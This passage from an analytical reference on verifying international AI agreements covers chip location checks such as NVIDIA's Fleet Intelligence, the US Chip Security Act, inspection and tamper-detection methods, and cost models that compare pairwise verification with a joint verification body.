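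Adding another partner therefore costs much more at these sites. If a state with forty data centres keeps five of them off the network, automation can check the other thirty-five, but each verifier has to send its own people to the five or accept somebody else's findings. Those five may well be the ones the state's rivals most want to check. An agreement could require every declared site to have a narrow connection that carries only challenges and replies, but the host state would have to be sure that nothing else could pass through it, and a military operator might refuse on principle.

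### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA has begun to use timed replies commercially. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described a then-unreleased option that customers could install to monitor their own GPUs. It would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with servers that NVIDIA runs. Blackwell chips would get the feature first, and NVIDIA was looking into supporting the older Hopper and Ampere chips.

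On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, would become mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese account based on reporting by The Register, explains how it works. The software collects each GPU's power use, temperature, hardware condition and configuration, together with network delays. The GPU signs this data, and the software sends it to NVIDIA's verification server. NVIDIA and BIS can then compare the result with the data centre named on the export licence.

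This is probably the closest thing so far to cheap location checks across many borders. NVIDIA can add customers in a thirtieth country without writing new software, and at most it may need another landmark there. But one company and one government do all the checking. The thirtieth country must accept checks without gaining the right to check anyone else, so the question of whose landmarks to trust does not arise. The requirement also covers only NVIDIA's chips and leaves out data centres in the United States, which any rival would insist on including in a treaty.

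NVIDIA can impose the system because its customers want to keep buying its chips. A government that had joined an agreement on equal terms would have less reason to accept the system, and China's cybersecurity regulator has already asked NVIDIA whether location features could serve as backdoors. Such a government would also need to know who measures the delay. A verifier can rely on a clock in its own landmark, but a delay measured and reported by software on the host's machine is only as trustworthy as that software.

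### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require location checks by law. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), which cites IEEE Spectrum. Under the committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment on covered chips that anyone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether a chip has gone illegally to a country of concern, as far as practicable and with techniques feasible on the date of enactment.

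The bill leaves the choice of mechanism to the Commerce Department. Either periodic on-site audits or timed signals would satisfy it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists company attestations as an option. The bill doesn't require anything that would impair a chip's operation. The Center for AI Safety quotes a clause that rules out reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.

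By 4 December 2026, the bill had not become law, but its prospects were good. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval the bill needed, had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Political pressure had grown during November, when a scandal at NVIDIA drew attention to allegations that Megaspeed, one of its large customers in Singapore, had helped restricted chips reach China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

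The semiconductor industry's main objection was technical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, replied that NVIDIA's own staff had reacted to the proposal in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's account of his interview with MIT Technology Review. The staff put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests to confirm his account. But less than three weeks later, the company required its foreign neocloud customers to install Fleet Intelligence. That makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, though a commercial launch doesn't show how well they withstand an owner who is trying to defeat them.

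Other critics worry about what the checks would expose. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, warned that a tracking system would attract hackers and could broadcast the location of sensitive sites. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), subtitled "Building an Attack Surface", argues that attaching the bill to defence legislation has prevented proper debate. Supporters answer that timing a signal requires neither a backdoor nor spyware. That is a fair reply to the fear of remote control, but not to the fear of disclosure, because the system's purpose is to tell somebody where the chips are. Members of a treaty would at least have agreed to disclose some location information to one another, and they could limit how precisely each verifier learned where the chips were.

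Hoefer also argued that a chip's location means little without context, because a GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Congress is trying to close this loophole in export control with separate rules on remote access. An agreement to limit AI development would face the same difficulty with every chip it covered.

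## What automated reports leave to human inspectors

Even if every declared chip in a rival state returned a valid report and a believable location each morning, the state's partners would still not know whether it had undeclared chips, whether it was using older ones that can't report securely, whether anyone had altered the hardware, or what the chips were computing. They would have to find out in other ways, most of which involve people. This work accounts for much of the residual cost of a pairwise arrangement, which is the cost that remains after the two states have automated everything they can.

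Baker and colleagues reason that a state that means to cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught, so a system of checks is roughly as good as its weakest part. They therefore propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three depend on equipment: security features inside the chips, taps on the network cables, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

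### Chips that nobody declared

To find undeclared chips, partners have to look for gaps in the records. The usual proposal is a register where operators list every AI chip they own and its location, and update the entry after each sale or move. Baker and colleagues describe a chain-of-custody scheme in which verifiers would pick chips at random and confirm each one's owner and location at every stage from manufacture to destruction. If suppliers' records showed that a state had bought 100,000 chips but its register accounted for only 90,000, the state would have to explain what happened to the other 10,000.

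New chips are easier to count than those already in use. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, fewer than twenty plants fabricate the most advanced chips, so counting could start at the factory if the chip-supplier states accepted oversight of production. But millions of AI chips were in use before anyone kept a register. New laws and the small number of manufacturers would help governments locate a significant fraction of them, according to the survey. Locating that fraction may not be enough if developers can scatter training across many small sites, as Harack and colleagues assume.

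Searching for secret data centres is less promising. Satellites can spot construction, but their images are unlikely to show whether a data centre contains AI chips, and the world has tens of thousands of data centres. According to the survey, a search might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered, but tracking the chips would be better for smaller sites.

People who work on a secret site may reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not counting the data centres' builders and maintenance staff. A covert project would need fewer people, but any of them might talk to a foreign inspector or contradict a colleague in an interview. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work, because a government can choose a small and loyal team, and AI may reduce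 the number of engineers it needs.

Intelligence agencies can work without the host state's consent, and the major powers already have them. Baker and colleagues suggest that a member with a weak service could rely on stronger ones. It might trust the United States to watch China and China to watch the United States, since each would do so in its own interest. If so, a thirtieth member would add little to the cost of intelligence, which favours pairwise arrangements. But the weaker members would have to take the findings on trust, and neither power has the same motive to expose its own allies.

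### Older chips

NVIDIA advertises attestation for chips from the Hopper generation onward, but even newer chips may not be secure against a state that owns them. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. NVIDIA shipped almost that many to data centres in 2023 alone.

States could instead fit older chips with a guarantee processor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates one to two years for development and another year for production and fitting, during which somebody would need physical access to every chip. The cost would grow with the number of chips, but the partners could share one design and one installation.

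It would be cheaper to treat old chips as objects to count. Inspectors can visit a declared site, pick serial numbers from the register at random, and ask to see those chips. If a fraction *p* of the declared chips is missing and the inspectors check *n* of them, their chance of finding at least one gap is approximately:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Inspectors who make 300 checks have a 95% chance of noticing that 1% of the chips are missing. The same number is enough for a building with 20,000 chips or 200,000, so the labour grows with the number of sites and hardly at all with the number of chips. Cameras can watch the racks between visits. According to the survey, registers and physical counts are highly feasible within a year, while location checks that use timed replies would take two to four years.

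Checking a random sample from the register can only reveal that declared chips are missing. To find undeclared chips, inspectors have to walk through the building and compare what they see with the declared layout.

### Altered hardware

A signed report is good evidence only if the chip is intact, so someone has to check for tampering. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors examine a random sample of chips. A stricter check would compare the circuits inside a chip with the approved design, which can mean removing the chip's layers and destroying it. Destroying a sample of 300 would cost $9 million at the price above. If thirty partners each insisted on a separate sample, the host state would lose 9,000 chips worth $270 million.

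Laboratory tests have limits too. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites an experiment in which researchers altered a chip during manufacture in a way that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. The paper is a working draft by Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It advises against trying to build a complex chip that two rival states could both trust. According to Cankaya, specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

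Cankaya relies on physical security instead. The partners would continuously monitor the perimeter of each data centre, everyone who goes in or out, and every device those people touch. Inspectors would periodically open a random sample of the equipment. Tamper-evident seals would help, since inspectors needn't examine everything behind an intact seal, but Cankaya wouldn't depend on seals alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that joint control of a site's perimeter and entrances would take less than two years to be ready, and tamper-evident chips one to five years.

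### What the chips are computing

Partners could find out what chips are computing by reading the operator's code and data, but these are among the host state's most valuable secrets. Several proposals therefore use a machine to inspect the code and data and report to the partners only whether the work complied with the rules. Cankaya's design does this with network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, and with recomputation, which reruns a piece of work to check whether it gives the declared result.

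When a chatbot answers a question, the chips that produce the answer belong to a closed group of perhaps a few hundred, which can exchange data with the outside only through tapped cables. As the answer leaves, the tap computes a fingerprint of the traffic and sends only that fingerprint to the verifier. The host state keeps the traffic. If the verifier picks this fingerprint at random weeks later, the host state must hand over the question, the answer and the model inside an isolated auditing room in its own data centre.

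That room holds at least three small groups of computers, one trusted by the host state, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They check that the data matches the fingerprint, run the model again, compare the answers, and test whether the agreement allowed this model and this use of it. The groups release a verdict only if they agree. The host state can check everything that leaves the room, so the verifier's computers can't easily send out the model.

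The sampling formula also applies here. If 3,000 randomly chosen pieces of work all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the work broke the rules, however large the data centre is. Cankaya argues that a modest chance of detection can be enough to deter a state that wants to keep its cheating secret. Such a state has reason to refrain if the chance of detection, multiplied by the harm it would suffer if caught, exceeds what it expects to gain.

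Tapping cables automates the reading of data but creates work for guards. The method fails if the host state has an untapped cable, so people have to inspect the wiring and watch for changes. They also have to investigate any mismatch, because a software error or a cosmic ray can cause one. Training is harder to monitor than chatbot answers because it involves far more chips exchanging far more data.

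Baker and colleagues describe a similar jointly trusted facility, in which the verifier supplies and secures the computers and the host state controls what information leaves. They would combine it with sensors on the chips. If a data centre used much more power than its declared work required, or did that work suspiciously slowly, it might also be doing undeclared work. Precise measurements could require one sensor or tap per chip, which would mean millions of devices. One per rack would be cheaper but would make undeclared work easier to hide.

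None of this is ready. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Cankaya aims for a system that states could install within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, that means less than $300 million and ideally less than $30 million. Some of the parts don't exist yet.

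Partners can share most of this equipment. If they choose the sample together, the same 3,000 checks serve all of them. The auditing room may be harder to share, because each partner has to trust at least one group of computers in it. Thirty partners who trusted only their own would put thirty groups into every data centre, all handling the host state's models and its customers' data. Cankaya considers almost any leak to a verifier unacceptable, so a host state would probably refuse to admit more groups long before the expense became a problem.

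Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually remove the need for the room. The host state could use one to show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the data, and any number of partners could check the same proof. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter language model, which is small by current standards. That may be fast enough for spot checks, but the proofs don't yet reproduce the exact arithmetic of AI chips.

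### Which costs multiply

The table sorts these checks by what makes their cost grow. The readiness estimates come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* unless the table names another source.

| Check | Cost grows with | Effect of each partner checking separately | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Chips and member states | Small, since all can read one register | Under a year |
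| Visits to count and examine chips | Sites | Visits multiply with pairs | Under a year for counting |
| Control of perimeters and entrances | Sites | Guards multiply with pairs | Under two years |
| Tamper-evident chips | Chips | Inspections of the samples multiply with pairs | One to five years |
| Taps and recomputation | Chips and sites | Auditing computers multiply with pairs | About five years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) |
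| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Sites and staff | Interviews multiply with pairs | Little preparation needed (Baker and colleagues) |
| National intelligence | Member states with capable services | Some duplication, which already exists | In use now |

Very few of the costs in the table have to grow with the number of pairs of states. Each chip needs one entry in the register and each cable needs one tap, however many states want the results. Costs multiply when each partner insists on doing its own checks.

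### Two data centres and thirty partners

For example, a state with two large data centres might join an agreement on what AI chips may compute, and each partner might want to send five inspectors to each centre twice a year, for five days at a time. None of the proposals above gives a price for an inspection, so the figures here are illustrative and assume that an inspector costs $2,000 a day, including travel and preparation.

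| Arrangement | Visits a year | Days with inspectors at each data centre | Inspector-days a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two partners, separate visits | 8 | 20 | 200 | $0.4 million |
| Ten partners, separate visits | 40 | 100 | 1,000 | $2 million |
| Thirty partners, separate visits | 120 | 300 | 3,000 | $6 million |
| Any number of partners, shared visits | 4 | 10 | 100 | $0.2 million |

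Visits from two partners are a nuisance, but thirty partners would need 300 days of inspections at each data centre every year. A year has only about 250 working days, so some teams would have to overlap. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear arms control, representatives of the host state accompany inspectors continuously. If each inspector here had one escort, the host state would need about fourteen full-time escorts. Its security service would also have to vet inspectors from thirty countries, several of them perhaps rivals, and each team would add to the risk that someone learns more than the agreement allows.

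The automated checks cost much less than the visits. Even two landmark servers for each of the thirty partners would cost no more than $450,000 a year at the IAPS prices, compared with $6 million for the visits. Taps and auditing computers could cost the host state far more than either the servers or the visits, but it can install one set for all partners, while each new partner adds four visits every year.

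Permanent guards would make the difference larger. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people. If thirty partners each wanted their own post at both data centres, they would need about 300 guards, compared with about ten if they shared one post at each centre.

The newcomer has to inspect its partners too. If they also have two data centres each, it must make 120 visits a year, which would keep roughly fourteen inspectors busy full-time. A large power can staff that, but a small state might have trouble finding fourteen people who understand AI hardware. If all thirty-one members inspected one another this way, they would make 3,720 visits a year. Shared inspections would reduce the number to 124.

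The partners would also learn very little from most of the duplicated visits. If each visit has a 20% chance of exposing a violation, independently of the others, then four visits have a 59% chance of exposing it, eight have 83%, and twenty have almost 99%. If thirty partners inspected separately, the remaining hundred visits would add about one percentage point. The members could make their shared inspections five times as frequent as in the table and still spare the host state 100 visits a year.

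Partners would accept shared inspections only if they believed the inspectors. Cankaya suggests that a host state could require teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. Such a team should also reassure the partners, because each partner needs to trust only one member to notice and report a problem. Partners could also keep a limited right to conduct their own inspections. If each of the thirty partners could demand one special visit every three years, the host state would receive up to ten more visits a year on average.

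Baker and colleagues write that a host state may find it easier to believe that a third party isn't there to steal secrets or damage equipment. They add that a third party may take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence unless governments shared it. As a compromise, they suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. That might make inspectors more acceptable to the host state, but it wouldn't reduce the number of visits unless other partners accepted the office's findings.

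Members could share inspections without founding an organisation, for example by taking turns to lead a mixed team. Someone would still have to train the inspectors, choose the dates and keep the records. Whether thirty states should pay for a permanent staff to do this depends on how its cost compares with that of the visits it would replace.

### Simpler agreements need fewer inspectors

States could agree only to declare where certain chips are, or to own no more than a certain number, without regulating what the chips compute. Baker and colleagues note that states with narrower claims to verify can skip or simplify some of the checks.

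Verifying a declared location requires the least human inspection. If a state promises to keep 50,000 specified chips in one building, its partners can rely mainly on signed reports and timed replies, and visit occasionally to count the chips. They need no taps, auditing room or access to code. If each of thirty partners sent two inspectors to each data centre for two days a year, the total would be 240 inspector-days instead of 3,000. Shared visits would still be more efficient, but many governments would think the saving too small to negotiate over. The argument from cheap reports largely holds for this kind of agreement.

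Checking a cap on chip numbers also doesn't involve the host state's code, but it requires a complete count. A state that promises to own no more than 100,000 chips can break that promise by hiding some, so partners need supply records and intelligence as well as reports. Individual states already do much of this work, or it serves all members at once, so it gives partners little reason to merge their inspections.

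States could also limit large training runs without looking at code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing chips into groups of, for instance, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The groups could still run models that answer written questions, but they couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors and cameras would only need to check the wiring. But the slow connections might hinder permitted work with images or video.

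The rule from the start of this reference, under which states test new models before deploying them widely, requires much more information. Partners would have to know which models were running and whether those models had passed the tests. Simple caps may also lose their value, because better chips and algorithms let a fixed number of chips do more each year. Members would have to keep lowering the cap or start checking what the chips compute, and those checks would bring back most of the inspection visits.

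## When pairwise checking costs less than a joint body

States can avoid duplicated inspections by paying one organisation to inspect for all of them, but they must then pay for its premises, director and permanent staff however few inspections it carries out. A small group of states may therefore find it cheaper to keep checking one another directly. A simple model can show roughly how many states it takes for a joint organisation to become cheaper. The amounts in the model are illustrative because no agreement of this kind exists yet.

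### Three layouts

Let *n* be the number of member states and *p* the yearly cost of one pairwise arrangement, including both sides' work. A joint body costs a fixed *F* a year to keep open, plus *u* for each member it checks.

If every state checks every other, each of the *n* states has *n* − 1 partners. Multiplying these numbers counts every pair twice, so the total is half the product:

all pairs = p × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

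Alternatively, two powers could each verify everyone, including each other, while the remaining states verified nobody. Each power would have an arrangement with each of the *n* − 2 other states, and the two powers would have one between themselves, which makes 2(*n* − 2) + 1 arrangements:

two hubs = p × (2n − 3)

A joint body needs only one relationship with each member:

joint body = F + u × n

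The thirtieth state adds 29*p* to the first total, 2*p* to the second and *u* to the third. Suppose *p* and *u* are both $1 million and *F* is $20 million.

| Members | All pairs ($m a year) | Two hubs ($m a year) | Joint body ($m a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 22 |
| 8 | 28 | 13 | 28 |
| 15 | 105 | 27 | 35 |
| 23 | 253 | 43 | 43 |
| 30 | 435 | 57 | 50 |

At these prices, it would make no sense for two states to found a joint body. All-pairs checking breaks even with the joint body at eight members and costs nearly nine times as much at thirty. With two hubs, checking breaks even at 23 members and costs only slightly more than the joint body at thirty.

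In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, the political scientists Thompson and Verdier do the same count for 100 states and get 4,950 pairs. They accept that a negotiation gets more expensive as more states join, but assume the cost rises more slowly than the number of pairs.

### What automation does to the balance

Suppose signed reports and timed replies cut *p* and *u* to $0.1 million each. That looks high for location checks alone, since published server prices come to $10,000 to $30,000 a year per pair, even if every state insists on its own landmarks. If *F* stays at $20 million, all-pairs checking remains cheaper up to 21 members, where it costs $21 million against $22.1 million for a joint body. With two hubs, the break-even rises from 23 members to 203, which is more than the United Nations has.

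With these numbers, the argument from cheap reports succeeds. A group of twenty states could include most of the states with large AI data centres, and they would save money by checking each other in pairs instead of using a joint body.

But automation may also make the joint body cheaper. Its staff could use the same checking software as everyone else, and it might need fewer inspectors and a smaller office. If *F* also falls tenfold, to $2 million, the break-even returns to eight members for all-pairs checking and 23 for two hubs, because every cost has fallen in the same proportion.

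When *p* and *u* are equal, the break-even for all pairs is

n = (3 + √(9 + 8F/p)) ÷ 2

The break-even point depends on prices only through the ratio of *F* to *p*. It grows roughly with the square root of that ratio, so the ratio has to rise about a hundredfold to raise the break-even point tenfold. If *F* were $20 million and all 193 United Nations members took part, all-pairs checking would be cheaper than a joint body only if each arrangement cost less than about $1,100 a year, or roughly half a day of an inspector's time at the rate assumed earlier.

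For two hubs, the break-even is *F*/*p* + 3, so it rises by one member each time *F*/*p* rises by one. Automation helps two hubs far more than it helps all pairs. At thirty members and the lower prices, two hubs cost $5.7 million a year, compared with $43.5 million for all pairs. If a joint body had to spend at least twice as much on each member as a pair of states spends on checking each other, it would cost more than two hubs however large the agreement grew.

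Whether the ratio would rise or fall depends on what the joint body does. If it mainly employs inspectors, automation should shrink it. If it mainly employs lawyers and diplomats to settle disputes, *F* will hardly change, and the ratio will rise as the checks get cheaper. The second case favours pairwise arrangements on cost, but agreements with many disputes also have the greatest need for somebody to settle them.

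### Visits and incompatible suppliers

Cutting *p* by 90% assumes that people do almost none of the work. In the earlier example of duplicated inspections, each partner spent $200,000 a year on visits to a state's two data centres, so two such states inspecting each other spend $400,000. Adding the automated checks brings *p* to $0.5 million. A joint body sends one team to each member, so its *u* is $0.3 million. With *F* at $20 million, all-pairs checking is then cheaper only up to ten members. For an agreement that covers only the declared location of chips, visits cost much less, and all-pairs checking stays cheaper up to 18 members.

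The basic model leaves out the added cost of incompatible suppliers. Suppose each verifier spends $500,000 a year per supplier on verification software and firmware reviews. In the all-pairs layout every state is a verifier, so thirty states together spend $15 million a year per supplier, compared with $1 million for two hubs and $500,000 for a joint body. The table shows the smallest number of member states at which the joint body costs no more than each alternative.

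| Assumptions | Joint body matches all pairs from | Joint body matches two hubs from |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | 8 members | 23 members |
| *p* and *u* cut to $0.1m | 22 | 203 |
| *F* also cut to $2m | 8 | 23 |
| *p* and *u* cut, with brief visits to check locations | 19 | 138 |
| *p* and *u* cut, with full inspections | 11 | 31 |
| *p* and *u* cut, with one supplier to support | 18 | 198 |
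| *p* and *u* cut, with four suppliers to support | 10 | 183 |
| Full inspections and four suppliers | 7 | 28 |

If states need full inspections and have to support four suppliers, the joint body becomes competitive at seven members, compared with eight without automation. Automation saves each state money on every partner, but each state also has to pay $2 million a year for its own software and firmware reviews, and it needs several partners to recover that expense. States could avoid most of the expense by sharing the reviews, which would require a shared reviewer.

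The model also overestimates how many pairs matter. Two members with no large data centres have little reason to check each other. Koremenos and colleagues include such asymmetries in their definition of the number of actors, and point out that on many issues a few states drive events while the rest are only nominally involved. If eight of the thirty members had all the large data centres and only those eight checked one another, there would be 28 arrangements rather than 435. If the other 22 also wanted to check the eight, there would be 204. An agreement can have many signatories and still be small enough for pairwise checking, provided that most of them are content to leave the checking to others.

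### Who pays, and who can check whom

No single state pays the total costs compared so far. With thirty members, *p* and *u* at $0.1 million and *F* at $20 million, all-pairs checking costs each state $1.45 million if partners split expenses equally. The joint body costs each member about $770,000 if all pay the same. With two hubs, each of the two powers pays $2.85 million if it covers all its own verification, and the other 28 states pay nothing but still have the trouble of being verified.

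At these prices, each power would save about $2 million a year by giving up its hub and paying an equal share of a joint body's cost, even though the members together would spend $17.3 million more. No government with a frontier AI industry would change its policy for $2 million. A power that prefers to run a hub presumably wants to see the evidence first-hand and keep other states from outvoting it.

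The states that pay are also likely to want control. Koremenos and colleagues conjecture that control over an institution becomes more unequal as members' contributions do, and they cite the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where the large economies that provide the capital have more votes. If two powers paid for all the landmark servers and inspectors, the other members would pay less than under any other arrangement, but they would probably also have the least control.

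*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) proposes something close to the two-hub layout. The draft agreement would halt the development of AI that is substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The United States and China would lead a coalition and verify compliance independently. They would also be the first members of its governing council, which could admit other powerful states later. Scher and colleagues want few parties to vote on changes so that the agreement can adapt quickly.

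The other members would accept a lot of scrutiny. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips provide, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. A university in Brazil with a few racks of AI chips would therefore have to move them into such a facility, and inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to them. If the two powers were the only members running their own checks, Brazil couldn't send inspectors to a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia in return.

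If the two rival powers both reported that a third state was complying, Brazil would have good reason to believe them, since each would want to expose a false report by the other. But their rivalry offers no protection if they agree to ignore a limit they both find inconvenient. They might also learn a good deal about other countries' AI industries while revealing little about their own.

Attestation could correct part of this imbalance cheaply. The two powers could forward the signed reports from their own data centres, and Brazil could check the signatures itself. It would still depend on the powers for visits and for intelligence about hidden sites. The powers could also refuse to forward anything, and the smaller states would have little leverage over them.

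Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join anyway, because the two powers have influence and the coalition could offer security and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions for states that need more persuasion. They concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist. Even their design adds a technical body to the two hubs to coordinate the restrictions and the verification. The coalition's authorities would also have to approve each training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Chips might report how many operations they had performed, but the authorities would still have to decide whether a run should go ahead.

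### Different terms for different members

A single treaty can be an expensive way to recruit states that need different inducements to join. Thompson and Verdier model a founder that compensates other states for the cost of complying so that they will join a regime. In a purely multilateral agreement, every state gets the same terms, so the founder has to offer all of them what the most reluctant one demands. In bilateral agreements, the founder can offer each state just enough to get it to join.

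Suppose the founder wants ten states to join. Nine would each join for $1 million worth of access to computing, and the tenth wants $5 million worth. A uniform offer costs $50 million, while separate offers cost $14 million. Thompson and Verdier call the $36 million difference the member surplus. But separate offers require ten agreements instead of one, and the nine extra agreements are worth making only if the transaction costs of negotiating and maintaining them are less than $4 million each.

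Thompson and Verdier include drafting, negotiation, monitoring and dispute settlement in transaction costs. Cheap attestation reduces the monitoring costs. In their model, bilateral agreements are most attractive when transaction costs are low and the member surplus is high. If all ten states wanted $1 million, the surplus would be zero, and one agreement would be cheaper than ten as long as agreements cost anything. Automation therefore strengthens the case for bilateral deals mainly where states need different terms.

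A founder can also mix the two approaches. It could offer all ten states a common treaty worth $1 million to each and sign a second agreement, worth another $4 million, with the tenth. The inducements would still cost $14 million, but the founder would pay two sets of transaction costs instead of ten. Alternatively, it could leave the tenth state out and save the money.

Verdier, writing about nuclear proliferation, argues that bilateral diplomacy is an efficient part of a multilateral regime. The superpowers can combine threats and bribes so that states that would give up little by complying join on the treaty's terms alone. Some states got more than the treaty offered, notably bilateral security guarantees, mostly from the United States. An AI agreement might develop in the same way, with common rules for everyone and separate bargains for the few states that would give up most.

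These results concern the form of the agreement and what joining it requires of a state. They don't determine who does the checking, because states could sign one treaty and verify it in pairs, or sign separate agreements that all rely on the same inspectorate.

### What cheap evidence leaves unsettled

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten ways to detect secret data centres or forbidden training. Five of them, including satellite images and the analysis of customs records, need little or no cooperation from the suspected state. The paper leaves four questions for later work: what powers an international institution should have, how it should make decisions, how states should share power in it, and what should happen after a violation. Cheaper detection doesn't settle any of these. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which surveys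 verification and enforcement, also stops at detection. It doesn't model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and it warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may become obstacles before technical limits do.

Ambiguous reports are probably the most common difficulty. Suppose a fire at a data centre stops 5,000 chips from reporting for two days. Twelve of the host state's 29 partners don't accept its explanation, and one of them stops sending its own reports in protest. A government that hasn't followed the dispute sees two members that have stopped reporting and can't tell that the second is punishing the first. Koremenos and colleagues observe that in the World Trade Organization a state may retaliate only with central authorisation, so other members are unlikely to mistake retaliation for a new violation.

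The members could write rules for such cases in advance. For example, they might excuse any outage that affects less than 1% of a state's chips and lasts less than three days. Software could apply this rule without a committee. But a dishonest state with a million chips could then hide almost 10,000 of them for three days at a time. If the treaty allowed only a few outages a year, the state could hide chips less often, but more honest states would break the rule by accident and need somebody to excuse them.

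Some cases will need human judgement whatever the rules. Harack and colleagues suggest that when an automated check finds a problem, human assessors could examine the evidence inside the neutral data centre and release only a yes or no answer. The assessors might have to accept restrictions, such as not working for any state or major AI company for several years. Two governments could hire these assessors jointly. If all 29 partners arranged their own, the groups might reach different verdicts on the same incident, such as a fire.

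States in a pairwise arrangement can take formal disputes to arbitration. Each side typically chooses one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. This needs no permanent court, and arguably even a poor court would be enough. Koremenos and colleagues cite Eric Posner's point that a court can make cheating less attractive even if it cannot tell who broke an agreement, because the collapse of a formal agreement damages both sides' reputations. If so, a well-publicised treaty deters some cheating even without a court.

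However, Posner's argument applies better to trade or debt than to AI. A state that expects a decisive advantage from a more powerful model may not care much about its reputation. Two arbitrating states might also settle on terms that suit them both and endanger everyone else, for instance by forgiving each other's violations. Other members would want to be heard, and a tribunal that hears thirty governments starts to resemble a permanent body.

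Accession raises a different problem. Koremenos and colleagues treat meeting an institution's entry requirements as a signal of good faith, because a state that intends to cheat will be less willing to meet them. The World Trade Organization requires applicants to change their domestic economic rules, and NATO requires them to meet political and military standards. If states join an AI agreement one partner at a time, a newcomer can start with its friends on easy terms. It might sign with 20 of the 29 existing members and publicly claim membership, while the other nine have no access to its data centres. The last of those nine to sign could also hold out for a concession unrelated to AI.

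An open treaty could prevent this by setting the same conditions for every applicant, such as declaring all its large sites and accepting every current member as a verifier. Signing would then create all 29 arrangements at once. The members would still need to decide whether the applicant had met the conditions, but they could do this by vote, and new members would join infrequently.

Firmware changes would arrive far more often. When a supplier fixes a security flaw, every verifier has to accept new reference values. If 20 partners have approved the fix and nine are still studying it, installing the update makes a chip fail nine checks, but delaying it leaves the chip open to attack. If four suppliers each issue six releases a year, thirty states that review them separately make 720 decisions, compared with 24 if they decide together. Even a conscientious reviewer who is a month late could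 hold up the whole agreement.

Agreeing on dates and formats for these changes is like setting technical standards, where, according to Koremenos and colleagues, states have no incentive to defect once they agree. They mention the International Telecommunication Union as a body that coordinates such choices without needing to punish anyone. A similar committee might be enough for routine changes under an AI agreement. Approving the changes is harder because a rival may suspect that the new firmware does more than fix a flaw, and an agreed schedule won't remove that suspicion.

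### How small the joint body could be

A supporter of pairwise arrangements can reply that none of this requires a large organisation. Model contracts could supply the rules on outages and arbitration, an open treaty could handle accession, and a committee could publish standards. *Choosing low-cost institutions in global governance* offers some support for this. It groups together informal intergovernmental organisations, international networks of officials, and public-private partnerships. On average, these cost much less to create, run, change and leave than treaty-based institutions, and their members give up less sovereignty.

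E-International Relations' *Low-Cost Institutions* explains that low-cost, informal bodies can't adopt legally binding rules or organise strong monitoring, so they suit problems where members have little to gain by defecting. By that standard, restraint in AI development is an unpromising case. If chips and landmark servers supplied much of the monitoring, an informal body's weakness there would matter less, but their signed reports couldn't make its rules legally binding.

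The Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates action against money laundering, is an example of a fairly light arrangement. Its members agree to apply common standards and let teams from other countries review how well they do so. Ansari cites a suggestion that states could coordinate oversight of computing in the same way, without a formal treaty. Each state would mostly inspect its own data centres, and its peers would check whether it did so properly. Harack and colleagues expect inspected states to prefer such indirect methods because they protect secrets, but verifying states to prefer direct methods because they provide more reliable information. Rivals that distrust each other's regulators would probably find peer review too weak on its own.

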